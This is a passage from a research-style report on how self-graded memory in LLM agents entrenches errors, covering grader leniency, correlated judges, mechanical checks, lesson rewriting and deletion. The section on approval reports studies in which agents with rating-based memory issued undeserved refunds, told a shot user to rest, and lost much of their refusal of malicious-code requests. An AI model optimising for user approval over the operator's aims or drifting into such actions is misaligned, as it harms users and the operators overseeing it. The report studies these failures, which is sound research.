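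False entries can remain even when the average recovers. If the system never regrades old entries, the faulty query about late orders keeps its "success" label and can mislead the agent whenever a similar question comes up. As the store grows, the query makes up a smaller share of it, but it may still be the closest match for questions about late orders.

The whole store becomes wrong only if the agent depends on its memory much more heavily. If e₀ + κ is below 1, the agent still gets some tasks right when every trusted memory is wrong, and the equation has exactly one resting point between 0 and 1, which is stable. If κ is 0.75 and the other values stay the same, a store that begins less than 80% wrong settles at 40% wrong, while one that begins more than 80% wrong ends up entirely wrong. If κ is above about 0.79, even a store that begins with no errors eventually fills with them.

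In this model, self-grading locks in the whole store only if the agent has little to rely on besides its memory. Chen and colleagues' experiment with an invented company came close to that condition, because the model had no other source for the figure.

### What the model predicts for a real agent

Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities on an agent that, much like our operations agent, answers questions by writing database queries. It answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD, a benchmark built on real databases. For each question, the system retrieved the four most similar past cases and showed them to the model with the grades the agent had given itself. The grades did not affect retrieval, so inflated grades could do harm only if the model trusted them.

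The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the four cases was an approved mistake, and on 61% when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the results gave a κ of 0.38. The grader approved 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong in the long run, compared with 28% without feedback. The observed figure was 42%.

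The measured agent was therefore in the stable regime: its store was badly contaminated but not collapsing. That conclusion seems safe, since the agent got 39% of questions right even with four misleading cases.

The evidence for compounding is weaker. An agent without memory failed on 47.6% of the same questions. If the same grader had judged its answers equally leniently, 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong, even with no feedback. The lower estimate of 28% assumes that clean memory would have reduced failures to 32%. But questions with clean retrieved cases may have come from easier databases, where the agent's earlier queries had also succeeded. The link between bad memories and failure held at each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which partly answers this objection but doesn't rule out differences between databases.

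Despite the false successes, the agent with self-graded memory did slightly better than the one without memory (54.0% against 52.4%). A wrong query can still contain useful information, such as the right table names. Inflated grades are therefore a reason to improve the memory, but not necessarily to switch it off.

### Why a second judge may not help

The obvious remedy is to have another model regrade the stored answers. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this with several kinds of checker on Haiku's factual answers. Each checker could lower a stored answer's score but not change its text. For each checker, the table shows how strongly its verdicts correlated with the truth, how strongly its errors correlated with Haiku's grading errors, and how strongly the stored scores correlated with the truth after regrading. That last correlation was 0.22 before regrading.

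| Checker | Verdicts and truth | Errors and Haiku's errors | Scores and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, told to criticise the answer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
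| Checker that retrieves outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| The correct answers | 1 | – | 0.97 |

GPT-5.4 had more knowledge than Haiku but often approved the same wrong answers. The checker that looked up evidence did far better. It lowered the scores of 123 approved answers and did not lower the scores of any of the 15 correct ones, although 15 is a small sample.

A short calculation shows why shared errors are such a problem. Let b be the first grader's error, and suppose the system moves each score a fraction α of the way toward a second grade. The second grader's error is βb + η, where β is how much of the first error it repeats and η is unrelated noise. The remaining error has the variance

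(1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η)

If β is 1, the second grader repeats the whole error, and no choice of α reduces the variance. Suppose the variance of η is a quarter of that of b. With the best α, a grader that shares none of the first grader's error removes 80% of the variance, and one that shares half removes 50%. Asadolahi and colleagues say a useful checker must follow the truth and make errors unrelated to the first grader's, which they call the Error-Independence Assumption. By their formula, though, a checker with partly shared errors can still help a little, so complete independence is ideal but not strictly necessary.

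Using more judges has the same problem. When the three GPT models agreed unanimously on Haiku's answers, they were right only 21% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. By the formula for correlated observations, nine such judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote on every dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers.

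Rescaling the grades doesn't help either. If the designer subtracts 0.3 from every score because the grader is known to be lenient, the faulty query still ties with every correct query that got the same grade. The system needs evidence about each query to tell them apart.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

A second model is a less independent check than a database query, because its training is much the same as the first model's, while the query result doesn't depend on either model's output. Looking up the answer to a factual question is also an independent check, but it comes close to having the correct answer in the first place, and many tasks have no source to consult.

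For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues therefore used cruder signs of failure in a method called LUCID. It flags a stored query if any of the following is true:

- The query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, or only empty values, for a question that should have an answer.
- It filters on a name that isn't in the question, such as "Hamburg" in a query about Lyon, which suggests that the agent copied the name from an old case.

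LUCID then changes the self-grade of a flagged case from success to failure. It leaves the text in the store, doesn't retry the task and needs no extra model calls. With this change alone, the agent's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%.

The result averages two runs with the questions in different orders. The gain was 1.9 percentage points in one run (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6), so its size is uncertain. But this comparison is better evidence than the feedback model's fit that inflated grades do harm, because the two versions of the agent differed only in their stored grades.

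LUCID misses many mistakes, since a query that counts the wrong column usually runs without trouble. It can help anyway if most of the cases it flags really are wrong. Let g be the average gain from demoting a wrong case and h the average loss from demoting a right one. If a fraction ρ of the flagged cases are wrong, demotion pays when

ρ > h / (g + h)

Demoting flagged cases helps overall if more than 50% of them are wrong, assuming a mistaken demotion does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a mistaken demotion does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 67%. In the experiment, 90% of flagged cases were wrong, compared with about 46% of all cases.

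A mechanical check can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), in which experts labelled over 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents, found that rule-based checks reject many runs that the experts considered successful. If the rule for the Lyon question accepts only "212" and the agent answers "212 orders", the system may store a good method as a failure. Since agents rarely retry methods recorded as failures, a failed check should probably lower an entry's score but leave the entry available for another test.

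### When approval stands in for success

Some systems avoid self-grades by asking users for ratings. These come from outside the model, but they measure whether the user was pleased, which may not be what the operator wants. A customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably give a high rating, and an agent that learns from ratings may conclude that it should refund everyone.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a memory of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In one, a customer asked, "What is your exchange_policy?" According to the memory, giving refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy had succeeded 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. In another case, a user reported having been shot in the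 chest. The memory contained angry reviews from people whom the agent had sent to hospital for problems that turned out to be minor. The same model advised the user to rest and breathe deeply.

With a memory, the seven models took such inappropriate actions at an average rate of 71.8%, while without one, none of them did. The rates varied widely between models. In one run for which Shao and colleagues give separate counts, GPT-5 acted inappropriately in 14 of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Their summary that leading models did so in more than 60% of cases is therefore true of the average, but not of GPT-5. A model judged whether the actions were inappropriate, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any agent.

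The experiment's design pushed the agents hard toward these actions. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, and the prompt defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of 90 or higher, so an agent that issued a refund was partly following its instructions. The experiment shows that a lopsided record can override a model's common sense, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would build such a record by itself.

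A second experiment addressed that question more directly. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B started with an empty memory and dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse. The logs showed that it had refunded an unreasonable request shortly before and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

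A single early success could cause this kind of entrenchment, though this is only one history. The incentives are also hard to check. The instructions that Shao and colleagues print for the simulated customer's ratings are about the sale of a drone, and they tell the customer to give a high score only if the agent lies about it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. The average rate of inappropriate actions across all models and scenarios rose from 12.5% without memory to 66% with it. Almost all of the 12.5% came from the sales cases, where the models acted inappropriately about half the time without memory, so ratings can't explain all of the behaviour there. The weakness is common but avoidable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted inappropriately in any scenario, with or without memory. The repetition used the same design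 and the same judging model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the objection that the memories were unusually one-sided still applies.

Both studies tried a simple remedy in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, which lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the repetition, the remedy lowered it from 66% to 53%, but two models got worse in the sales cases.

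Scoring approval separately from the operator's aims is more reliable. *TAME* (2026) attributes this kind of drift to updating memories based on task success alone, and treats trustworthiness as a separate quantity that must stay above a minimum. For refunds, the software could check whether the order qualifies under the company's policy before counting a high rating as a success, so the undeserved refund would earn no points. In medicine, the relevant result may arrive days later, and Shao and colleagues point out that patients who were badly harmed may never leave a rating. Designers of medical agents therefore shouldn't let immediate ratings raise a lesson's score.

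Even an accurate record of successes can leave out something the operator cares about. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent gather memories from ordinary software tasks, and the share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. But the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect in seven models that had learned only from harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, the agent carried out 51% of harmful web requests, up from 37%. When they added an equal amount of ordinary instructions instead of memories, it carried out 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

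The grades for these tasks may all have been correct. The memories described how to complete tasks and contained almost nothing about when to decline them. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added examples of refusals, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

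## How mistakes pass from old records into new lessons

Even a reliable grade may arrive after a mistake has spread to other entries. Suppose the operations agent follows the lesson "use the backup first" for sixty exports before its designer notices that the main exporter works better and deletes the lesson. The store still holds those sixty runs, and the agent may later retrieve one as an example and copy it. A monthly summary may also contain an edited version of the lesson, and a model that reads the sixty runs to find new lessons may write the old one again.

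### Copying an earlier run

Some memory systems store whole trajectories and show the agent the ones that best match its current task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how closely agents follow these examples. For each task, they compared the new request with the retrieved one, and the agent's new output with the retrieved output. For an agent that answers questions about health records by writing code, they compared requests by meaning and outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. The more alike the requests were, the more alike the outputs were. They call this the experience-following property.

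The correlation doesn't prove that the agent copies, because similar requests often have similar correct answers. Stronger evidence comes from a test with a driving agent, which plans a car's path for the next few seconds. The researchers compared the agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but saw a reference path in each one instead of the agent's own path. The original agent did worse from the start, and when it stored all its runs, the gap kept growing. Its errors served as examples for later runs, and the outputs of those runs became examples in turn. The researchers call this error propagation.

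The exporter agent is especially likely to copy past runs because the request is almost identical every morning. If it stores Monday's run, it may start with the backup on Tuesday. If the backup works again, the store then holds two examples of using it. The agent can behave as if it had a lesson about the backup, although no model wrote one.

### Choosing which runs to store and which to delete

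Xiong and colleagues also tested whether a grader could keep bad examples out of the store. Ida's slides for a Japanese reading group, *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (2026), list the published success rates for four agents.

| Agent's task | Fixed set of correct runs | Store every run | Lenient grader decides | Trained grader decides | Correct answers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a hidden formula | 67.5% | 55.5% | 63.2% | 67.4% | 71.0% |
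| Health-record questions | 16.8% | 13.1% | 26.2% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| Driving | 40.1% | 32.3% | 36.9% | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| Detecting network attacks | 71.5% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 85.4% |

All four agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored none of their own. Storing only the runs that matched the correct answers raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on average over storing everything. When a lenient grader (GPT-4o-mini in the three realistic tasks) chose which runs to store, the gain was less than half as large. Inflated self-grades therefore do harm here by adding flawed examples to memory, which the agent will copy. Training the grader on 300 labelled examples recovered much of the lost gain, but a designer would need those labels for each kind of task.

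The researchers then added rules for deleting records. One rule removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved over a set period, much as Codex expires unused memories. The other, history-based rule removes a record if the average result of the tasks in which the agent used it falls below a threshold. Combined deletion removes a record if either rule applies.

The history-based rule can catch stored runs that are correct but mislead the agent because they match the wording of a new task that needs a different answer. A check at storage time misses this problem, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. They point out that the results of later tasks can serve as labels for the quality of stored records, with no extra annotation. Like any success count, though, these labels underrate records that the agent uses only on hard tasks.

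When grading used correct answers, history-based deletion changed the four agents' success rates by between −1.2 and +4.2 points. By Ida's figures, combined deletion left the average almost unchanged while shrinking the store by up to 80%. The paper's first version, from 2025, reported that selective addition and combined deletion gained an average of about 10 points over storing everything. The published abstract no longer gives that figure, and the published results imply a gain of about 21 points when grading uses correct answers. Nearly all of the gain comes from selective addition, so the main benefit of deletion is a smaller store.

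Deletion also needs a good grader and enough trials. Suppose the exporter system checks each run after five uses and deletes it if fewer than 70% of the first tries that copied it succeeded. It will delete about 66% of the runs that start with the backup, but also about 26% of the runs that start with the main exporter. Deleting a run also leaves in place any later runs that already copied it.

### Rewriting a lesson after every task

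In many systems, a model revises the stored lessons after each task. It merges similar entries, adds details and removes what looks redundant, and the next revision starts from the result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this process in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), under conditions that should have favoured it. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had already solved the 19 chosen puzzles without memory, and it wrote its lessons from the correct solutions.

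The model solved 18 of the 19 puzzles after writing lessons from all the solutions at once, but only 10 after ten rounds of revising its lessons after each puzzle. The failure rate for GPT-5.4 in the abstract is 54% of the puzzles, but in the detailed results it is about 47%.

The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had already solved, probably by luck in some cases. They therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory. Its average score was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth, since the model had memory in both.

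After the first round, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten repetitions. If its chance of solving a puzzle had stayed at one half, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The model built its memory from scratch in each repetition, so it seems to have repeatedly written misleading lessons about the same puzzles.

The pattern isn't limited to weak models or simple memory software. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested them on 50 puzzles. The table shows each model's accuracy without memory, at its peak and after 400 updates.

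| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Each fall is overstated, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Comparing the last column with the first is more reliable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with lower scores than they had without memory, GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended higher.

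### How a false claim survives a correction

When a model sees evidence against two false claims, it can correct one and miss the other in the same update. Choi and colleagues documented a trajectory in which this happened. The agent's summary placed it in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The new summary gave the right room but still described the pot as containing something.

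The model repeated its claim about the pot through several more observations of an empty pot, then made it vague and finally dropped it, without ever stating that the pot was empty. The model had corrected the location but later got it wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. A designer who checks only whether a false sentence is gone would count the pot as a successful correction and might miss the return of the wrong room. Choi and colleagues picked this trajectory after the fact, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Their system, KEEPER, changes the model's training and achieves higher task scores, but those scores don't establish that false claims disappear sooner.

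Zhang and colleagues tested what makes repeated rewriting harmful by giving GPT-5.4 the same solved puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and restricting what the model could do at each update.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Edit, add and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
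| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Store the solved puzzles themselves, without lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletion raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0%, a gain of 20.8 points. Among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. The paper names editing as the most damaging step, but on these figures, reading the old lessons did about as much harm. That finding matters more for entrenchment, because it means an early lesson can affect how the model interprets later evidence even if it is never edited. The remaining gap of 6.6 points reflects what the model lost when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

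The harm from old lessons depends on how often the model updates its store of lessons. When the model received eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, perhaps because there were fewer updates in which an error could carry over. Hiding them also prevents the model from noticing duplicates, and with eight puzzles per update the store eventually outgrew the model's context. Forbidding edits still helped, and so did allowing deletions. The results for the restricted versions have no error margins, so small differences between them mean little.

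An automatic method for improving prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising it from 47.9% to 66.3% after ten rounds of rewriting. The resulting prompt instructed the model to work from the puzzle's own examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. This reduces the harm from a bad memory but doesn't correct the memory itself.

### Writing the old lesson again

A false lesson can return even if the model writing new lessons never sees the original text. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The agent reads a lesson and acts on it, the system stores the run, and a model later writes a new lesson from that run. Because the old lesson influenced the agent's actions, the model can infer the same rule from them.

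The sixty exports show how this could happen. The backup works on about 36 mornings. On the other 24, the agent switches to the main exporter, which works about 19 times. So about 55 runs produce a file, and all of them begin with the backup. A model that searches the successful runs for common features will find this one and may write "successful exports start with the backup".

The same runs also contain evidence against this lesson. The backup worked in 36 of 60 attempts (60%) and the main exporter in 19 of 24 (79%). The difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which is not conclusive but is reason enough to try the main exporter first for a while. The comparison may understate the main exporter's reliability, because the agent used it only on mornings when the backup had failed, and some of those failures may have come from a problem that affected both tools.

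### Deleting a lesson and tracing its descendants

If the designer deletes only the first lesson, the new lesson about successful exports stays in the store. Wang and colleagues express this with sets. A lesson's parents are the stored lessons that the agent had in its context during the runs from which a model wrote it. Its descendants are its children, their children and so on. Let D be the set of the first lesson's descendants in the store, and R the set of entries that the designer deletes. What remains is

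D after deletion = D − R

If R contains only the first lesson, D doesn't change. To find the descendants as well, a designer needs records of which lessons the agent read in each run and which runs the model read before writing each lesson. Many systems don't keep these records. The table compares the two kinds of deletion for the exporter agent.

| Entry | What it came from | Deleting only the first lesson | Tracing its descendants |
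|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the backup first" | Monday's run | Deleted | Deleted |
| Sixty export runs | The agent, following that lesson | Unchanged | Kept, with a note that the agent had read the lesson |
| "Successful exports start with the backup" | Thirty of those runs | Unchanged | Withdrawn until a model has compared the tools' success rates |
| "The accounting folder has moved" | Two of those runs | Unchanged | Checked and kept |

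After the first kind of deletion, the agent reads the surviving lesson the next morning and starts with the backup again. After the second, the system counts 36 successes in 60 attempts and 19 in 24, and a model can write a lesson favouring the main exporter.

Tracing should lead to a review rather than automatic deletion. After two months, almost everything the agent knows about exports comes from Monday's lesson, including the correct note about the folder. The runs are also worth keeping, since their results are still valid evidence about both tools.

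Wang and colleagues also break down the chance that a faulty lesson returns into three parts:

chance of storing a faulty descendant = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model writes from at least one run in which the agent had read a faulty lesson. The second factor, α (alpha), is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η (eta) is the chance that the system stores it. If the agent had read the faulty lesson in 60 of 80 stored export runs, and the model reads five of the 80 at random, q is about 99.9%. If α is 40% and η is 90%, then each time the model writes a lesson, there is about a 36% chance that the system stores a faulty descendant of the old one.

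Deleting the first lesson changes none of these factors immediately. Excluding the sixty runs would reduce q to zero but discard three quarters of the evidence. Counting results by tool should lower α, and a check before storage lowers η. The formula describes one act of writing, so it can't show whether errors become more common or disappear over a year. A high α also doesn't prove that errors were inherited, because lessons from unaffected runs may be faulty just as often.

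### Keeping the runs and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each task, the system retrieves up to five similar runs and chooses how to use them. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or have a model extract action patterns from successes, draft a strategy from successes, or write warnings from failures. The agent uses this guidance for one task, and the system then discards it.

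The system learns which of these four approaches to use. It averages their past results on similar tasks, subtracts a small penalty for the extra model call, and adds an upper-confidence bonus for approaches with few trials. It also picks one at random 10% of the time. But it only explores ways of using memory, not the agent's choices in the task. The exporter system might try all four approaches without ever making the agent start with the main exporter.

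In the experiments, each agent practised on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online purchases) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). The table shows the success rates for five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the average of all nine.

| Model and benchmark | Reflexion | Runs only | Lessons only | Runs and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
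|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of all nine | 52.9% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

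Anti-Persistence was best in seven of the nine combinations. With Gemma, Reflexion was slightly better on ALFWorld, and storing both runs and lessons was better on ScienceWorld. Both differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so they don't show that stored lessons are better for Gemma. They suggest, though, that discarding lessons matters less with some models than with others.

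Some of the worst results may have little to do with false lessons. With runs and lessons in memory, Llama averaged only 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, which suggests that it often stopped almost immediately. Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs both in what it discards and in choosing how to use the runs. On WebShop and ALFWorld, that choice beat every fixed approach the researchers tried with Qwen.

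A narrower comparison changed only whether the system kept its guidance after the task. Discarding the guidance led to higher success rates in all four settings. With Llama, it raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. With Qwen, it raised success from 92.7% to 96.0% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 54.0% on WebShop.

### Whether errors are inherited

The comparison between keeping and discarding guidance is good evidence that storing lessons caused harm in those four settings. It doesn't show that mistakes passed from old records into new lessons, because a stored lesson can also do harm directly each time the agent reads it.

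Wang and colleagues used the logs of earlier runs to check whether harmful lessons led to other harmful lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than those without one, by as much as 55 percentage points with Llama on ALFWorld.

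The researchers describe this as an association, and hard tasks could produce it even if new lessons inherited nothing from old ones. If the system retrieves a lesson mainly for hard tasks, and a model writes new lessons from those tasks, both the old and new lessons will look harmful. The flags are also rough. A lesson needed only three tasks to qualify, so a single failure could move its success rate by 33 points. The paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group.

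Two smaller experiments controlled what the agent read. In the first, Qwen attempted 30 AppWorld tasks under each of three conditions. It succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with versions of those skills that contained a wrong rule. The content of the skills affected the results, but Qwen completed only about one task fewer with the wrong rules than with no skills. The skills also stayed fixed, so no new skills could descend from the wrong ones.

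The second experiment tested whether a filter makes stored lessons safe. GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before storage, which raised the success rate of a lessons-only memory on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Lessons that pass a check can evidently still interfere with guidance written for the task. This layer was also fixed, so the result reflects the effect of keeping lessons, not of new lessons inheriting from old ones. Neither experiment has error margins.

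A direct test would delete the same false lesson from two copies of a memory store. One copy would keep the runs that followed the lesson. The other would instead hold runs on the same tasks by an agent that had never read it. If a model then wrote the false lesson more often from the first copy, the difference must have come from the runs. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, so error reproduction remains plausible but not directly demonstrated.

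### What raw records cost

If lessons decay and reproduce their errors, a designer might prefer to store only raw trajectories. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with raw trajectories in its context, 75% with lessons from ACE, 57–69% with lessons from two other systems, and 52% without memory. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons (74%) than with any selection of raw trajectories (at most 70%).

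Raw runs can also spread mistakes. Under Anti-Persistence, the exporter agent would discard its note about the backup each day and keep the run that followed it. After a week, the five most similar successes might all begin with the backup, and a model asked to find a strategy in them would write much the same note every morning. The note could no longer build up a ranking score, but the agent would behave the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can still spread indirectly like this.

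Runs take up far more room than lessons. In the experiments, Anti-Persistence needed about 9.3 model calls per task, slightly fewer than the 9.5 of a memory that only retrieved runs. But a call that includes five full trajectories uses more tokens than one that includes five sentences, and the call count doesn't reflect that. When the system retrieved ten runs instead of five, Qwen's success rate fell from 96.0% to 91.3% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 48.7% on WebShop.

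General lessons also carry over to new tasks better than a pile of examples does. An agent that has exported orders, invoices and refunds can combine what it learned into one rule about date formats and apply it to a new kind of file. Zhang and colleagues accept that raw histories can't grow forever, and that agents will eventually need abstraction to compress their experience and transfer it to new tasks. *Closing the Feedback Loop* points out that an agent that keeps every lesson fills its context with stale and contradictory rules, while one that discards whatever fails has nothing to fall back on when the old conditions return. For example, the rule "Start with the backup while the main server is down" is useless for most of the year, but the agent will need it during the next outage.

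A sensible compromise is to treat runs as the evidence and lessons as replaceable summaries. The model would write lessons in batches from the original runs, without seeing the old wording. Larger batches do seem to help. In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% with one puzzle per update and 59.0% with 32. That was still well below the 76.6% from raw solutions.

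For the exporter agent, software could keep a running count of each tool's successes, which takes up one line however many mornings it covers. A model could then rewrite the export lesson once a month from that line and a few recent runs. The designer could then delete most of the older runs, but could no longer check whether the count had missed something, such as an outage that affected both exporters. It therefore makes sense to keep runs longest for lessons that steer the agent away from a tool or govern actions it can't undo.

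## How much early tasks change where an agent ends up

Suppose a company installs the same operations agent in four offices on the same day, with the same model, instructions and two exporters but separate memory stores. If early accidents become entrenched, the four agents should come to behave differently, because the main exporter will fail during the first week in some offices and not in others. A year later, one office might start every morning with the backup while the other three start with the main exporter. The same divergence occurs in the Pólya urn, where long-run shares vary randomly from one run to the next.

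Entrenchment should therefore make identical agents' scores diverge, but chance and differences in task difficulty do too. A language model picks its words partly at random, so even an agent without memory gets different results when it repeats the same tasks. An agent given harder tasks will also score lower, whatever it has stored. Before attributing the spread in scores to early lessons, a researcher has to know how large it would be without them.

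### Spread between identical runs

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory methods three times each on the same tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes a short step-by-step workflow after a success and shows the agent all its workflows. ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons after every run, which are more general than AWM's workflows, and retrieves those most relevant to the current task. Neither method gives confirmed lessons a higher rank, so a lesson can gain influence only through what the agent does and writes next.

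The tasks came from WebArena (812 web-browsing tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the lessons. After each task, it received the benchmark's verdict instead of grading itself, which removes a large source of error. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that when a model judged the runs, 53–60% of ReasoningBank's "success" entries on shopping tasks came from runs that had failed. Errors from self-grading can't explain Ye and colleagues' results, although the benchmark's checker also made a few mistakes.

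The three benchmarks cover 12 groups of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons for the two methods. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 comparisons, lower in five and unchanged in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 percentage points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

The published results also allow a rough estimate of how much spread luck alone would produce. If an agent passes a task with probability p, three attempts give mixed results with probability

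1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

On the GitLab tasks, the agent without memory passed 63.3% at least once in three runs and 45.0% all three times, so its results were mixed on 18.3%. If a task's chance of passing is p, three independent runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) is therefore 0.183/3 = 0.061, and the score on 180 tasks should have a standard deviation of √(0.061/180), or 1.8 points. A standard deviation calculated from only three runs is more than a quarter too low on average, so the measured value should be about 1.3 points. The table compares this estimate with the measured value for four groups of tasks.

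| Tasks | Expected from luck alone | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GitLab | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| WebArena, maps | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| WebArena, several sites | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| SCUBA, administration | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The largest relative increase in spread, 600% for AWM on SCUBA's administration tasks, is mostly due to a baseline that was small by chance. The three runs without memory happened to finish within one task of each other, and AWM's spread was only slightly larger than chance alone would produce. The spread was larger than expected by chance in 14 of the 24 cases, which is weak evidence that memory increases it.

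The evidence that ReasoningBank increases the spread is somewhat stronger. Its spread exceeded the estimate in 8 of 12 groups, and after three more WebArena runs it was still larger than the no-memory agent's in five of six. But Ye and colleagues found weaker evidence with two other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

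A better experiment would separate differences between the stores from luck during the test. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, freeze an agent's memory at several points and test a read-only copy on tasks it hasn't seen. They repeat the tests and also run them with the memory switched off. If each office's frozen store took the same test k times, the variance of the offices' average scores would be

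variance between stores + (variance from luck / k)

With enough repetitions, only the difference between stores remains. To test whether the early weeks caused that difference, the researchers could copy each store after 50 exports and let several copies continue separately. If copies of the same store end up alike while different stores still differ, the first 50 exports determined the outcome.

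### The same tasks in a different order

Reordering the tasks gives a cleaner comparison because their overall difficulty stays the same. Ye and colleagues ran WebArena and VisualWebArena in the default order and two random orders.

| Benchmark and method | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
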